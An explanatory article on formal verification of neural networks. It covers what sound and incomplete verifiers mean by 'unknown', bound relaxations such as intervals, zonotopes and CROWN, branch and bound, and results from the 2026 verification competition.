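# Sound but incomplete neural network verifiers and the meaning of "unknown" verdicts

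## What a verifier is asked and what its three answers mean

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network behaves as required on every input in a stated region. The region might contain all slightly altered versions of one photograph, or all the ways another aircraft can approach head-on. Engineers want such proofs because testing covers only the inputs tried, and a network that does well on a large sample can still fail on an input very close to one in the sample. A verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Verified" means that no input in the region breaks the requirement, "falsified" means that at least one does, and "unknown" means that the verifier established neither.

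A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of nodes. A node multiplies each number from the previous layer by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function called an activation function. Much of the research on verification deals with one such function, the rectified linear unit, or ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. In their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) write a layer as zᵢ = σ(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where W holds the weights, b holds the constants and σ is the activation function. Because σ is nonlinear, the layers can't be reduced to a single linear formula, which would be easy to check.

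### The question

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, put the verification problem in one line:

for all x in C, h(x) > 0.

Here C is the region of inputs. The function h runs the network on x and reduces its outputs to one number, which is positive when the outputs are acceptable and zero or negative otherwise. The whole statement is called the property. Almost any requirement can be written in this form with a suitable choice of C and h.

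In image classification, the network gives each possible class a score and picks the class with the highest one. Let x₀ be a photograph that the network classifies correctly. C is a box around x₀ containing every image whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most some small amount ε (epsilon), and h is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. If the correct class, "cat", scores 7.1 and the runner-up, "dog", scores 5.9, the margin is 1.2. If the margin is positive everywhere in the box, no change to the photograph within these limits can change the network's answer.

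Even a small box of this kind contains too many images to test one at a time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), is the latest report on a competition that has compared verifiers every year since 2020. It describes a benchmark of small colour images with 3,072 pixel values each and an ε of 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale. Even if each value could only stay the same or move one full step up or down, the box would contain 3 to the power of 3,072 images, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

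The control case comes from aviation. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its developers explored replacing a lookup table of over 2 GB with 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. In this system the lowest score wins. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote down ten properties for these networks. Their third says that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The region C is exact:

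- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- bearing of the intruder within 0.06 radians of straight ahead
- heading of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own, at least 3.10 radians (nearly opposite)
- own speed at least 980 feet per second, intruder's speed at least 960

h can be the score of "clear of conflict" minus the lowest of the other four scores. When h is positive, some turn beats "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues proved the property for all 42 networks to which it applies, in just under eight hours of total computing time. Earlier certification work on the system had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which in their view could not rule out a faulty advisory between the simulated points.

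### The three verdicts

To refute a property, a tool needs only one counterexample, an input in C for which h is zero or negative. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a very simple example. The network is f(x) = x, the region is all x within 0.1 of 1, and the property is that the output is at least 1. The input 0.99 lies in the region and gives 0.99, so the property is false.

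To prove a property, a tool usually needs a lower bound on h, which is a number that h provably cannot fall below anywhere in C. If that bound is above zero, the property holds for every input in C.

Competition reports call these outcomes "unsat" and "sat", which newcomers tend to read the wrong way round. The file given to the tool describes a violation, and the tool has to determine whether anything satisfies that description. "Unsat" (unsatisfiable) therefore means that no violation exists and the property is verified, while "sat" means that a violating input exists and the property is falsified. Everything else counts as "unknown". Ladner and colleagues score an explicit "unknown", a timeout and a runtime error identically. This broad use of the word makes sense because none of the three shows whether the property is true.

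A "falsified" verdict means that the network violates the property as written, but the property may describe safe behaviour poorly. Katz and colleagues' second property requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. It failed on 35 networks, but the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn they may keep advising one even when the intruder is distant. The counterexamples were genuine, but the property needed revising.

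### Sound, complete and terminating

Three terms describe how far one can rely on a method.

- A verifier is *sound* if it never returns "verified" when the property is false.
- It is *complete* if it returns "verified" whenever the property is true, given enough time.
- It is *terminating* if it always finishes after a finite number of steps, which may still be far more steps than anyone can wait for.

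Soundness or completeness alone does little to make a verifier useful. A program that prints "unknown" for every problem is sound, and one that prints "verified" for every problem is complete. The terms become useful when we compare the three verdicts with whether the property actually holds.

| Verdict | The property is true | The property is false |
|---|---|---|
| Verified (unsat) | Correct | Wrong proof: **soundness forbids this** |
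| Falsified (sat) | False alarm: **completeness forbids this** | Correct |
| Unknown | Missed proof: **completeness forbids this, given enough time** | Missed counterexample: neither forbids this |

Soundness rules out only one case, a "verified" answer for a false property. An "unknown" from a sound verifier is therefore compatible with both a true property and a false one. A complete verifier also returns "verified" for every true property if it runs to the end, so if it finishes without returning that answer, the property must be false. A run that hits its time limit doesn't support this inference.

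A verifier can return "unknown" whether the property it checks is true or false. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden nodes that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output that adds the two. The output is never more than 1. Suppose the verifier only adds up the largest value each hidden node can take, which gives an upper bound of 2. This bound is valid but loose. It proves that the output stays below 3, but not that it stays below 1.5, which is true. It also can't settle whether the output stays below 0.9, which is false because x = 1 gives an output of 1. With only this bound, the verifier has to return "unknown" for both 1.5 and 0.9.

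The same thing happens with real tools. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier entered in the 2026 competition, looks for counterexamples with a standard attack, then computes bounds with two methods in turn, and returns "unknown" if none of these steps gives an answer. On the 186 ACAS Xu problems, it verified 54 properties, falsified 38 and left 94 open. Three stronger tools settled all 186, each finding 139 true and 47 false. By subtraction, 85 of the 94 properties that SuperSimple left open are true and 9 are false, but its output doesn't show which are which.

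The ratio of 85 to 9 applies only to this tool on this benchmark, and it is reversed on another benchmark in the same competition, so an "unknown" verdict does not by itself mean that the property probably holds.

### Searches that find nothing

That other benchmark was built to defeat falsifiers. A falsifier searches for counterexamples but does not try to prove that none exist. The best-known kind is a gradient attack such as projected gradient descent. It starts at a point in the region and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which h falls fastest, moving back into the region whenever a step leaves it. Verifiers commonly run such an attack before they begin the computationally heavy part of their work.

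A falsifier searches for counterexamples, whereas a sound verifier tries to prove that none exist. The falsifier's counterexamples can be trusted because anyone can check them by running the network on the input and seeing whether h is positive, though rounding errors can make this check unreliable when h is very close to zero. Failing to find a counterexample proves nothing, because the search tries only a handful of points and can get stuck where every small step makes h larger.

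Zhou and colleagues turned this weakness into a test for verifiers. They trained 26 networks to misclassify certain chosen inputs but withstand attacks everywhere else, then discarded every planted counterexample that a stronger attack could find. That left 206 known counterexamples that ordinary attacks miss. The 2026 competition used 60 problems of this kind. SuperSimple's attack found no counterexample in any of them, while the organisers credited the verifier α,β-CROWN with counterexamples in 45. Most of the properties that SuperSimple left open here were false. The benchmark is artificial, and a network trained without such tricks may hide far fewer counterexamples. But a user who knows only that an attack found nothing cannot tell which kind of network was attacked.

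Some tools report "verified" when a search finds no counterexample. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that such a search is complete, because it correctly returns "true" whenever no counterexample exists, but it is not sound. SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, works roughly like this. It samples the region, pushes the most promising samples towards the extremes of the output, and reports "unsat" if the range it has seen contains no violation. Its developer accurately describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, but a reader who saw only "unsat" in a results table would not know that.

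### Conflicting vocabulary

Authors use "sound" and "complete" differently, and the differences can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *Sciduction* (2012), a paper on verifying and synthesising systems in general, calls a verifier complete if it outputs "NO" whenever the system fails its specification. For a verifier that can only output "YES" or "NO", this is soundness as defined above, since a tool that outputs "NO" for every faulty system never outputs "YES" for one. The two terms swap meanings depending on whether one takes the tool to be establishing that the system is correct or that it has a fault.

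Other differences are smaller. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls an algorithm sound only if its proofs are valid and its counterexamples are genuine, and complete if it produces one or the other in finite time. Liu and colleagues define "complete" in two ways in the same survey. In their introduction, a complete algorithm reports that a property holds whenever it does. In their formal definition, it must also never return "unknown", which rules out the bottom-right cell of the table too.

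"False positive" has opposite meanings in different papers. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, describes soundness as "No False Positives". A positive there is a certified property, so a false positive is a wrong certification, the most dangerous error a verifier can make. In the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), completeness prevents false positives, because a positive is an alarm and a false one is only a nuisance.

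"Sound" and "complete" have the meanings given in the list above, even where the cited papers use different terms. We call a "verified" verdict on a false property a wrong proof, and an apparent violation with no real counterexample a false alarm. We do not use the term "false positive".

### Why a tool has to give something up

No verifier for computer programs in general can be sound, complete and certain to finish. Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will halt, and Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. This limit does not apply to ReLU networks, because they have no open-ended loops and only finitely many cases. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and fixing that choice for every ReLU turns the network into a linear formula that standard methods can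 check. Katz and colleagues used this fact to prove that their procedure, in exact arithmetic, is sound and complete and can always be made to terminate. However, it may take too long to be practical. One ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and so up to 2 to the power of 300 combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. On many problems, verifiers can skip nearly all of these combinations, but the verification problem is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential growth in computing time in the worst case. A developer who cannot wait usually keeps soundness and gives up completeness, by computing bounds on a simpler approximation that includes everything the network can do.

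## How loose bounds produce "unknown"

An incomplete verifier encloses the input region in a simple shape and passes that shape through the network layer by layer, enlarging it wherever the exact result would be too complicated to keep. Researchers call this approximation a relaxation. The final shape bounds the network's possible outputs. If every output in it satisfies the property, the verdict is "verified". Otherwise the verdict is "unknown", because the network may produce the violating outputs or the enlargement may have added them.

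A network small enough to check by hand shows how much each kind of enclosure loses. It has one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden nodes, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x − 0.5). Its output is

f(x) = a − 2b = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5).

The output is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Its maximum is therefore 0.5, so the property f(x) ≤ 0.6 is true. A verifier can prove this only if its upper bound on f is 0.6 or less.

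### Intervals

The enclosure that takes the least computation records only the lowest and highest value of each node. Since the ReLU never decreases, it turns an interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Node a has inputs in [−1, 1] and outputs in [0, 1], while node b has inputs in [−1.5, 0.5] and outputs in [0, 0.5]. The upper bound on a − 2b is then 1 − 2·0 = 1.

An upper bound of 1.0 doesn't prove that f stays at or below 0.6, so the verdict is "unknown". The bound is loose because it combines a = 1, which requires x = 1, with b = 0, which requires x to be at most 0.5. No single input produces both values, but intervals don't record which input produced which value.

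Intervals lose precision even in layers that contain no ReLU. Suppose two inputs each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next computes half the sum and half the difference of those two results, which recovers the original inputs. Interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] for each output of the first layer and [−2, 2] again for each output of the second, where the true range is [−1, 1]. After ten such pairs of layers, the intervals are 1,024 times too wide. Trained networks rarely contain layers that cancel exactly, but their nodes all depend on the same inputs, and the loss of precision can compound with depth in the same way.

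### Zonotopes and the triangle

A zonotope avoids this loss by storing each node as a linear expression in the inputs, plus error terms of known size. A linear layer turns these expressions into new linear expressions, so the verifier does not have to enlarge the zonotope.

Only some of the ReLUs need any. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2024), in *ConstraintFlow*, a programming language for writing verifiers, set out the three cases. If a node's input is always positive, the ReLU passes it on unchanged, and if it is always negative, the ReLU outputs zero. Both cases are exact. A node whose input can take either sign is called unstable, and the verifier has to enclose its ReLU in something simpler. A zonotope uses two parallel lines with slope λ = u/(u − l), where l and u are the bounds on the node's input z:

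λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λ(z − l).

For node a the slope is 1/2, so a is at most 0.5x + 0.5. For node b it is 0.5/2 = 0.25, so b is at least 0.25(x − 0.5) = 0.25x − 0.125. Subtracting twice the second line from the first gives

f(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 − 2(0.25x − 0.125) = 0.75.

The terms in x cancel, which intervals could not achieve, and the bound falls from 1.0 to 0.75. That is still above 0.6.

The triangle relaxation is tighter at each node. It keeps the same upper line but uses both pieces of the ReLU as lower limits:

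ReLU(z) ≥ 0, ReLU(z) ≥ z, ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These three inequalities enclose a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. (A shape is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.) Because the constraints are all linear, a linear programming solver can find the largest output they allow. In the example this occurs at x = 0.5, where the triangle allows a to be as high as 0.75 and b as low as 0, so the bound is again 0.75. In the real network a is 0.5 at this point, so the whole excess of 0.25 comes from the upper line over node a.

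### CROWN and the choice of slope

Solving linear programs for a large network is slow, because the verifier also needs bounds l and u for every hidden node. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a faster method called CROWN. It bounds each activation function with one line above and one line below, which may have different slopes. For an unstable ReLU, the upper line is usually the triangle's, and the lower line is αz for some α between 0 and 1. Any α in that range is valid, since αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

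CROWN then works backwards from the output. To get an upper bound, it replaces each node that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each node that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. It repeats this through the earlier layers until only the inputs remain. This is known as back-substitution. The result is a linear function of the inputs, c·x + d, and its maximum over a box that extends ε in each direction from x₀ needs no solver:

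c·x₀ + d + ε(|c₁| + |c₂| + …).

For a network with more than 10,000 nodes, Zhang and colleagues computed a certified bound in about one minute on a single processor core. The time grows with the square of the number of layers, because every hidden layer needs its own pass back to the input. A verifier can shorten these passes by stopping at an intermediate layer and using that layer's interval bounds, but Singh and colleagues note that this makes the resulting bounds less precise.

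In the example, back-substitution gives f(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 − 2α(x − 0.5), whose maximum over x in [−1, 1] is

|0.5 − 2α| + 0.5 + α.

The bound on f now depends on α, the slope of the lower line under node b. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes CROWN's default as adapting the slope to each node's bounds so that the line stays close to the ReLU. The area between the line and the ReLU is (1 − α)u²/2 + αl²/2. For node b, with l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, the area is 0.125 at α = 0 and 1.125 at α = 1, so the default slope is 0. The resulting bound on f is 1.0, no better than with intervals, while α = 0.25 gives a bound of 0.75. The default slope fits node b best in isolation but gives a looser bound on f because it leaves the 0.5x from node a uncancelled.

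Optimised CROWN, or α-CROWN, chooses the slopes by their effect on the final bound. It adjusts every slope α by gradient ascent, the same kind of small-step search that attacks use. In the example, the bound is 1 − α up to α = 0.25 and 3α beyond it, so the search settles at 0.25. Stopping the search early is still sound because every slope it tries gives a valid bound.

The zonotope reached 0.75 without search because its fixed slope for node b happens to be 0.25. Fixed slopes do worse on other problems. For a network that is just a single ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], the zonotope's lower line allows outputs down to −0.5, while a lower line with slope 0 gives the exact minimum of 0. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues certified distances up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin did, an earlier method that uses the zonotope's parallel lines.

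| Method | Upper bound on f | f ≤ 0.8 (true) | f ≤ 0.6 (true) | f ≤ 0.4 (false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.0 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| CROWN, default slope | 1.0 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Zonotope | 0.75 | Verified | Unknown | Unknown |
| Triangle | 0.75 | Verified | Unknown | Unknown |
| α-CROWN | 0.75 | Verified | Unknown | Unknown |

### A false property with the same verdict

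The last column of the table is for the property f(x) ≤ 0.4, which fails at x = 0.5. None of the five methods can refute it. An upper bound of 0.75 doesn't prove that any output exceeds 0.4, since the same bound also allows outputs above 0.6, and f has none. Tightening the bound to exactly 0.5 would prove f(x) ≤ 0.6, but it wouldn't refute f(x) ≤ 0.4 unless the verifier also knew that some input reaches the bound.

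A falsifier can settle it. Every input between 0.4 and 0.6 is a counterexample. From x = 0.2 or x = 0.8, a gradient attack climbs towards 0.5 and finds one, provided its steps are small enough not to jump over them. From x = −0.5 it never moves, because the gradient there is zero. f is flat over half of the input range, so an attack with a single random start fails about half the time. Practical attacks therefore restart from many points. By combining a bound of 0.75 with the input x = 0.5 found by an attack, a verifier can settle every property of the form f(x) ≤ t except those with 0.5 ≤ t < 0.75, which are all true.

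### The limit of the triangle

Better slopes can't lower the example's bound below 0.75. Salman and colleagues proved more generally that no method that relaxes each activation function separately, as a function of its own summed input, can do better than the tightest convex shape around that function, which for a ReLU is the triangle. They showed that the same limit applies to earlier methods that used the dual, a companion optimisation problem whose solutions are also valid bounds, and called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

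They also measured whether the barrier matters in practice. Using a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes and more than 22 years of total computing time, they solved the triangle relaxation exactly for a range of image classifiers. On ten images of handwritten digits, they compared the largest distance certified as safe with the smallest distance at which a gradient attack succeeded. For networks trained normally or against attacks, the attack's distance was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. Solving the relaxation exactly closed little of the gap left by a fast approximate method. The gap alone doesn't show that the bounds are loose, since the attack might have missed closer counterexamples. But where an exact verifier finished, its distance was much closer to the attack's than to the certified one.

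Salman and colleagues trace the looseness to three sources. The relaxation treats each node in a layer as if it could take any value in its range independently of the others. Loose bounds in early layers enlarge the triangles in later layers. Each unstable ReLU also adds its own error.

The first of these accounts for the example. Nodes a and b both depend on x, and the following inequality holds for every x between −1 and 1:

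a ≤ (x + 1)/3 + (2/3)b.

When b is 0, x is at most 0.5, and the inequality keeps a at or below 0.5. The separate triangles allowed a to reach 0.75 there. With this one inequality added, the linear program returns an upper bound of exactly 0.5 and proves f(x) ≤ 0.6. Constraints that link several nodes are called multi-neuron relaxations, and they can recover precision that no choice of slopes can. Useful ones are hard to find because a layer of 1,000 nodes contains almost half a million pairs. One approach, semidefinite programming, accounts for interactions within a whole layer, but it isn't always tighter than the triangle. The competition winner α,β-CROWN adds extra inequalities of this general kind, called cutting planes, to its fast linear bounds.

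*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcame the barrier with a relaxation that is tighter than the triangle but still handles one neuron at a time. A fast algorithm based on this relaxation proved more than the best possible algorithm restricted to triangles. The relaxation can be tighter because a node usually sums many inputs, and the triangle uses only the range of the sum. It would not help in the example, where each node has a single input and the triangle is already the tightest convex shape for one node.

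### Bounds alone against the 2026 winner

The 2026 competition included a direct test of how much such bounds can prove on larger networks. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote SuperSimple as a baseline for what a non-expert could achieve with simple methods and modest hardware. It computes bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses both methods but also splits hard problems into cases. The table compares how many properties the two tools proved on eight of the competition's benchmarks.

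| Benchmark | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | 120 | 121 |
| Image classifiers trained in three ways (CORA) | 21 | 25 |
| Handwritten digits under realistic distortion | 53 | 64 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 54 | 139 |
| Networks rewritten to be harder (ReluSplitter) | 28 | 96 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 14 | 59 |
| Image classifiers trained for certification | 0 | 27 |
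| CIFAR-100 image classification | 0 | 127 |

SuperSimple is weaker than the winner mostly at proving properties. Both tools found 33 counterexamples on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 categories, and 29 on malware. So on CIFAR-100, SuperSimple left at least 127 true properties as "unknown" but missed none of the counterexamples that the winner found.

The zero for CIFAR-100 makes linear bounds look weaker than they are. The benchmark's designers had removed every image that plain CROWN could verify, to keep the problems hard. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and had 100 seconds per problem on networks with 17 or more convolutional layers, so in some cases it may have run out of time before α-CROWN had tightened its bounds. ACAS Xu gives a fairer comparison because the competition has used the same ten properties for years without filtering out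 easy ones. Bounds without splitting proved 39% of the true properties in that benchmark.

### Why some networks are easier to bound

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The malware networks have between 102,000 and 1.5 million parameters, against 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network, yet SuperSimple proved nearly all the malware properties and less than half of the ACAS Xu ones. The number of unstable nodes and the width of their input ranges matter more. For a node with inputs in [l, u], the triangle's upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). The gap is 0.5 for inputs in [−1, 1] and 0.05 for [−0.1, 0.1], and a node that is always positive or always negative has no gap. ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of distance, angle and speed, which probably makes many nodes unstable at once. Ladner and colleagues had no description of the malware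 benchmark when they published, so we can only guess why it is so easy.

ReluSplitter, a tool built by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, isolates the effect of unstable nodes. It takes a network and a property and produces a second network that computes the same function but has more unstable nodes. For example, if a node's value z always lies between 1 and 3, its ReLU outputs z unchanged and needs no relaxation. But z also equals 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z), and both of these new ReLUs are unstable. Because the two networks compute the same function, the property is true of both or neither. A verifier may still prove it for the original and return "unknown" for the rewritten network, so an "unknown" can depend on how a network is written as well as on the function it computes.

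Training can also tighten the bounds. Some developers compute a certified bound during training and adjust the weights to improve it. Salman and colleagues compared two networks on handwritten digits with ε = 0.1, each with two hidden layers of 100 nodes. One was trained to withstand gradient attacks and the other to improve a certified bound. For the attack-trained network, the exact triangle relaxation failed to certify 61.6% of the test images. The researchers could show that 16.3% were misclassified or had a counterexample, which left 45.3% without a verdict. An exact solver with a one-hour limit proved that at least 27.2% of all the images were safe even though the triangle relaxation could not certify them. For the bound-trained network, the relaxation failed to certify 17.2% of the images. The researchers could show that 14.5% were misclassified or had a counterexample, which left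 only 2.8% without a verdict (the figures are rounded).

Interval bounds are loose for most networks, but a network can learn weights for which they are tight enough to be useful. Salman and colleagues point to earlier work in which developers trained networks against these bounds and, after careful tuning, reached the best verified accuracy of the time.

This kind of training doesn't remove the problem. SuperSimple proved none of the 27 properties that the winner proved on networks trained for certification, though many of that benchmark's properties were chosen because they had taken the winner's software a long time. Training for tight bounds can also make a network less accurate, and the loss of accuracy grows with the size of the region. When the training used ε = 0.3, the triangle's figure was within half a percentage point of the exact one, so the triangle left almost no images undecided.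 But the network misclassified 39% of the unaltered test images, compared with 2% for a normally trained network of the same shape.

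## Why complete verifiers also return "unknown"

When a bound is inconclusive, a verifier can split the problem into smaller parts and bound each one separately. This helps because a relaxation usually loses less precision on a smaller part. Researchers call this method branch and bound, and the best tools in the 2026 competition rely on it. For a ReLU network, it settles every property if it runs long enough, but in practice many runs end before that.

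### Splitting the problem

The algorithm keeps a list of open parts, which at first holds only the whole region. It then repeats four steps:

1. Take a part from the list and compute a bound for it.
2. If the bound proves the property there, discard the part.
3. If a counterexample turns up, stop and return "falsified".
4. Otherwise, split the part in two and put both halves on the list.

The verdict is "verified" when the list of open parts is empty. Real programs can also stop earlier. The pseudocode in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) leaves the loop when the time limit passes and returns "Unknown" if any part is still open.

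Take the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) again, with x between −1 and 1. The best bound without splitting was 0.75, too high to prove f ≤ 0.6. Now cut the range at x = 0. On the left half both ReLUs output zero, so f is exactly 0. On the right half the first ReLU outputs x, and only the second, b = ReLU(x − 0.5), still needs a relaxation. Its input now lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the zonotope's lower line has slope 0.5, and

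f(x) ≤ x − 2·0.5(x − 0.5) = 0.5.

One split lowers the bound from 0.75 to 0.5, which proves f ≤ 0.6. With plain intervals, each part takes less time, but the same proof needs five splits if the verifier halves each unproved part. The narrowest of the six final parts lie just above x = 0.5.

A verifier can also split on a neuron instead of an input, treating the positive and negative cases of an unstable ReLU separately. The example has two ReLUs and so four combinations of signs, but one is impossible because x can't be both below 0 and above 0.5. In the other three, f equals 0, x or 1 − x. Once every sign is fixed, a linear programming solver can find the exact maximum. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) explain in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* that this makes the method complete for ReLU networks. Solving the case where f equals x also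 refutes f ≤ 0.4, which bounds alone could not do.

Splitting on inputs doesn't always end this way. Suppose the property f ≤ 0.5 is true and the verifier uses only intervals. A part that starts at x = 0.5 and has width w gets the upper bound 0.5 + w. This is above 0.5 however small w becomes, so the verifier could halve that part forever.

### Mixed-integer and SMT solvers

Some verifiers hand the case analysis to a general solver. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and one such variable per ReLU is enough to record its sign. Let p be the ReLU's input, y its output, s the amount by which p falls below zero, and t a variable that is either 0 or 1. The constraints are

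p = y − s, 0 ≤ y ≤ M(1 − t), 0 ≤ s ≤ Mt,

where M is at least as large as p can get in either direction. If t is 0, then s is 0 and y equals p. If t is 1, then y is 0 and p is negative or zero. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, note that a suitable M is only sure to exist if the region limits every input. The solver then runs its own branch and bound over the values of t.

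If bounds computed beforehand fix the sign of a ReLU's input, the search can leave out that ReLU's binary variable t. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) measured the effect on solving time in two digit classifiers with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each. The one with 121 possibly unstable ReLUs on average took a mean of 3.5 seconds, and the one with 546 took 136 seconds. A far larger network, with 48,064 ReLUs of which 312 were possibly unstable, took 46 seconds.

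The other route uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines a search over logical cases with a solver for arithmetic. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues built in 2017, stores the input and output of each ReLU as two variables. It lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU relation and repairs one violation at a time. It splits on the sign of a ReLU's input only after repairing that ReLU five times. If a contradiction follows from an early split, Reluplex can undo all the later splits in one step.

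Postponing the splits made a large difference. Katz and colleagues gave several solvers eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit on each. Two general SMT solvers solved none, and two others solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver, solved three in about a second each but timed out on every query that required case splits. Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

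### What completeness assumes

The completeness theorem applies to a program with unlimited time and memory, exact arithmetic and a piecewise linear network. The developers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, write in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) that it always returns true or false for ReLU networks "given enough time". In the 2026 competition, however, PyRAT had 100 seconds for each CIFAR-100 problem, and it left 81 of the 200 unresolved, although the networks were ReLU networks.

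A complete verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time, since every split adds a part to the list. Rounding errors can also prevent a valid proof, as well as produce a wrong one. If the true bound on a part is barely good enough, a small error can leave that part open, and further splitting may not help. Exact arithmetic would avoid rounding, but Katz and colleagues estimate that it is usually at least ten times slower than the floating-point arithmetic computers normally use. Their verifier, Reluplex, therefore uses floating point and measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps.

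Smooth activation functions cause a different problem. For example, a network that subtracts one of two identical hidden nodes from the other always outputs 0, and a verifier might have to prove that the output never exceeds 0. If the nodes are ReLUs, one split at zero makes both linear, and the upper bound on the difference is exactly 0. If they are sigmoids, which are S-shaped, no finite number of splits makes them linear. A verifier that encloses each node between two straight lines always leaves a small gap, so its bound stays slightly above 0. It can prove that the output never exceeds 0.001, or any other positive number, but not that it never exceeds 0.

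For such networks, a developer can promise completeness only up to a tolerance, a small number δ. The verifier splits until the gap on every open part is below δ. It then either proves that h, the quantity the property requires to be positive, is positive everywhere, or finds an input where h is less than δ. That input isn't necessarily a counterexample, because h may still be positive there.

### The doubling of cases

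Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so in the worst case doubling the time limit lets a verifier handle only one more undecided neuron. Twenty undecided neurons give about a million combinations, and forty give about a trillion. A verifier that checked a million combinations per second would need almost 13 days for forty neurons and 36 years for fifty.

Real searches usually need far fewer splits than the worst case. When Reluplex ran on the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often fixed the signs of all the others. Among the properties that Katz and colleagues checked on many networks, the hardest took 1.5 million splits in total across its 41 completed runs, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of signs.

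No known method can guarantee such savings on an NP-complete problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the question is whether a violating input exists. NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class. A fast method for one would give a fast method for all, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

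Katz and colleagues published the result in 2017, but their proof had gaps. Sälzer and Lange repaired them in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) and an extended paper in 2022. The original proof used the violating input as the certificate, since anyone can check it by running the network. But the proof set no limit on how many digits that input might need, so the certificate could be too long to check quickly. Sälzer and Lange instead used the sign of each ReLU as the certificate. Fixing the signs leaves a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It also follows that if a counterexample exists, one of limited length exists.

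The second half of the proof shows that the question is as hard as any in NP. It translates logical formulas into networks. Each formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them at once. Each variable becomes an input that should be 0 or 1, and each clause becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃),

which is 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1 and 0 if all are 0. But inputs can also take values in between. Two inputs of 0.5 satisfy the clause although neither is true. The network therefore needs an extra component that rules out such values, and the original version of it let through some solutions that matched no valid assignment. Sälzer and Lange closed this gap too. The 2026 competition includes a benchmark of 100 networks built on the same idea, from formulas whose answers the designer knew in advance.

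The problem stays NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. But Sälzer and Lange show that it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of nonlinear nodes stays below a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network is.

### How runs end without an answer

Most inconclusive runs probably end at a time limit, but many stop much earlier. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gave verifiers 900 seconds per problem. More than half of the inconclusive verdicts came near the limit, and almost a third came in the first few seconds, which the paper attributes to tools rejecting the problem outright.

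Verifiers commonly reject a network because it contains an operation they don't support. Bright, a 2026 entrant from the University of Kent, accepts only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs. Another entrant, Agate, couldn't handle operations whose output size depends on the input. SobolBox, the sampling tool, returns "unknown" for any network with more than 21,201 effective inputs, the most its sampling method supports. These rejections don't indicate whether the property is hard to prove.

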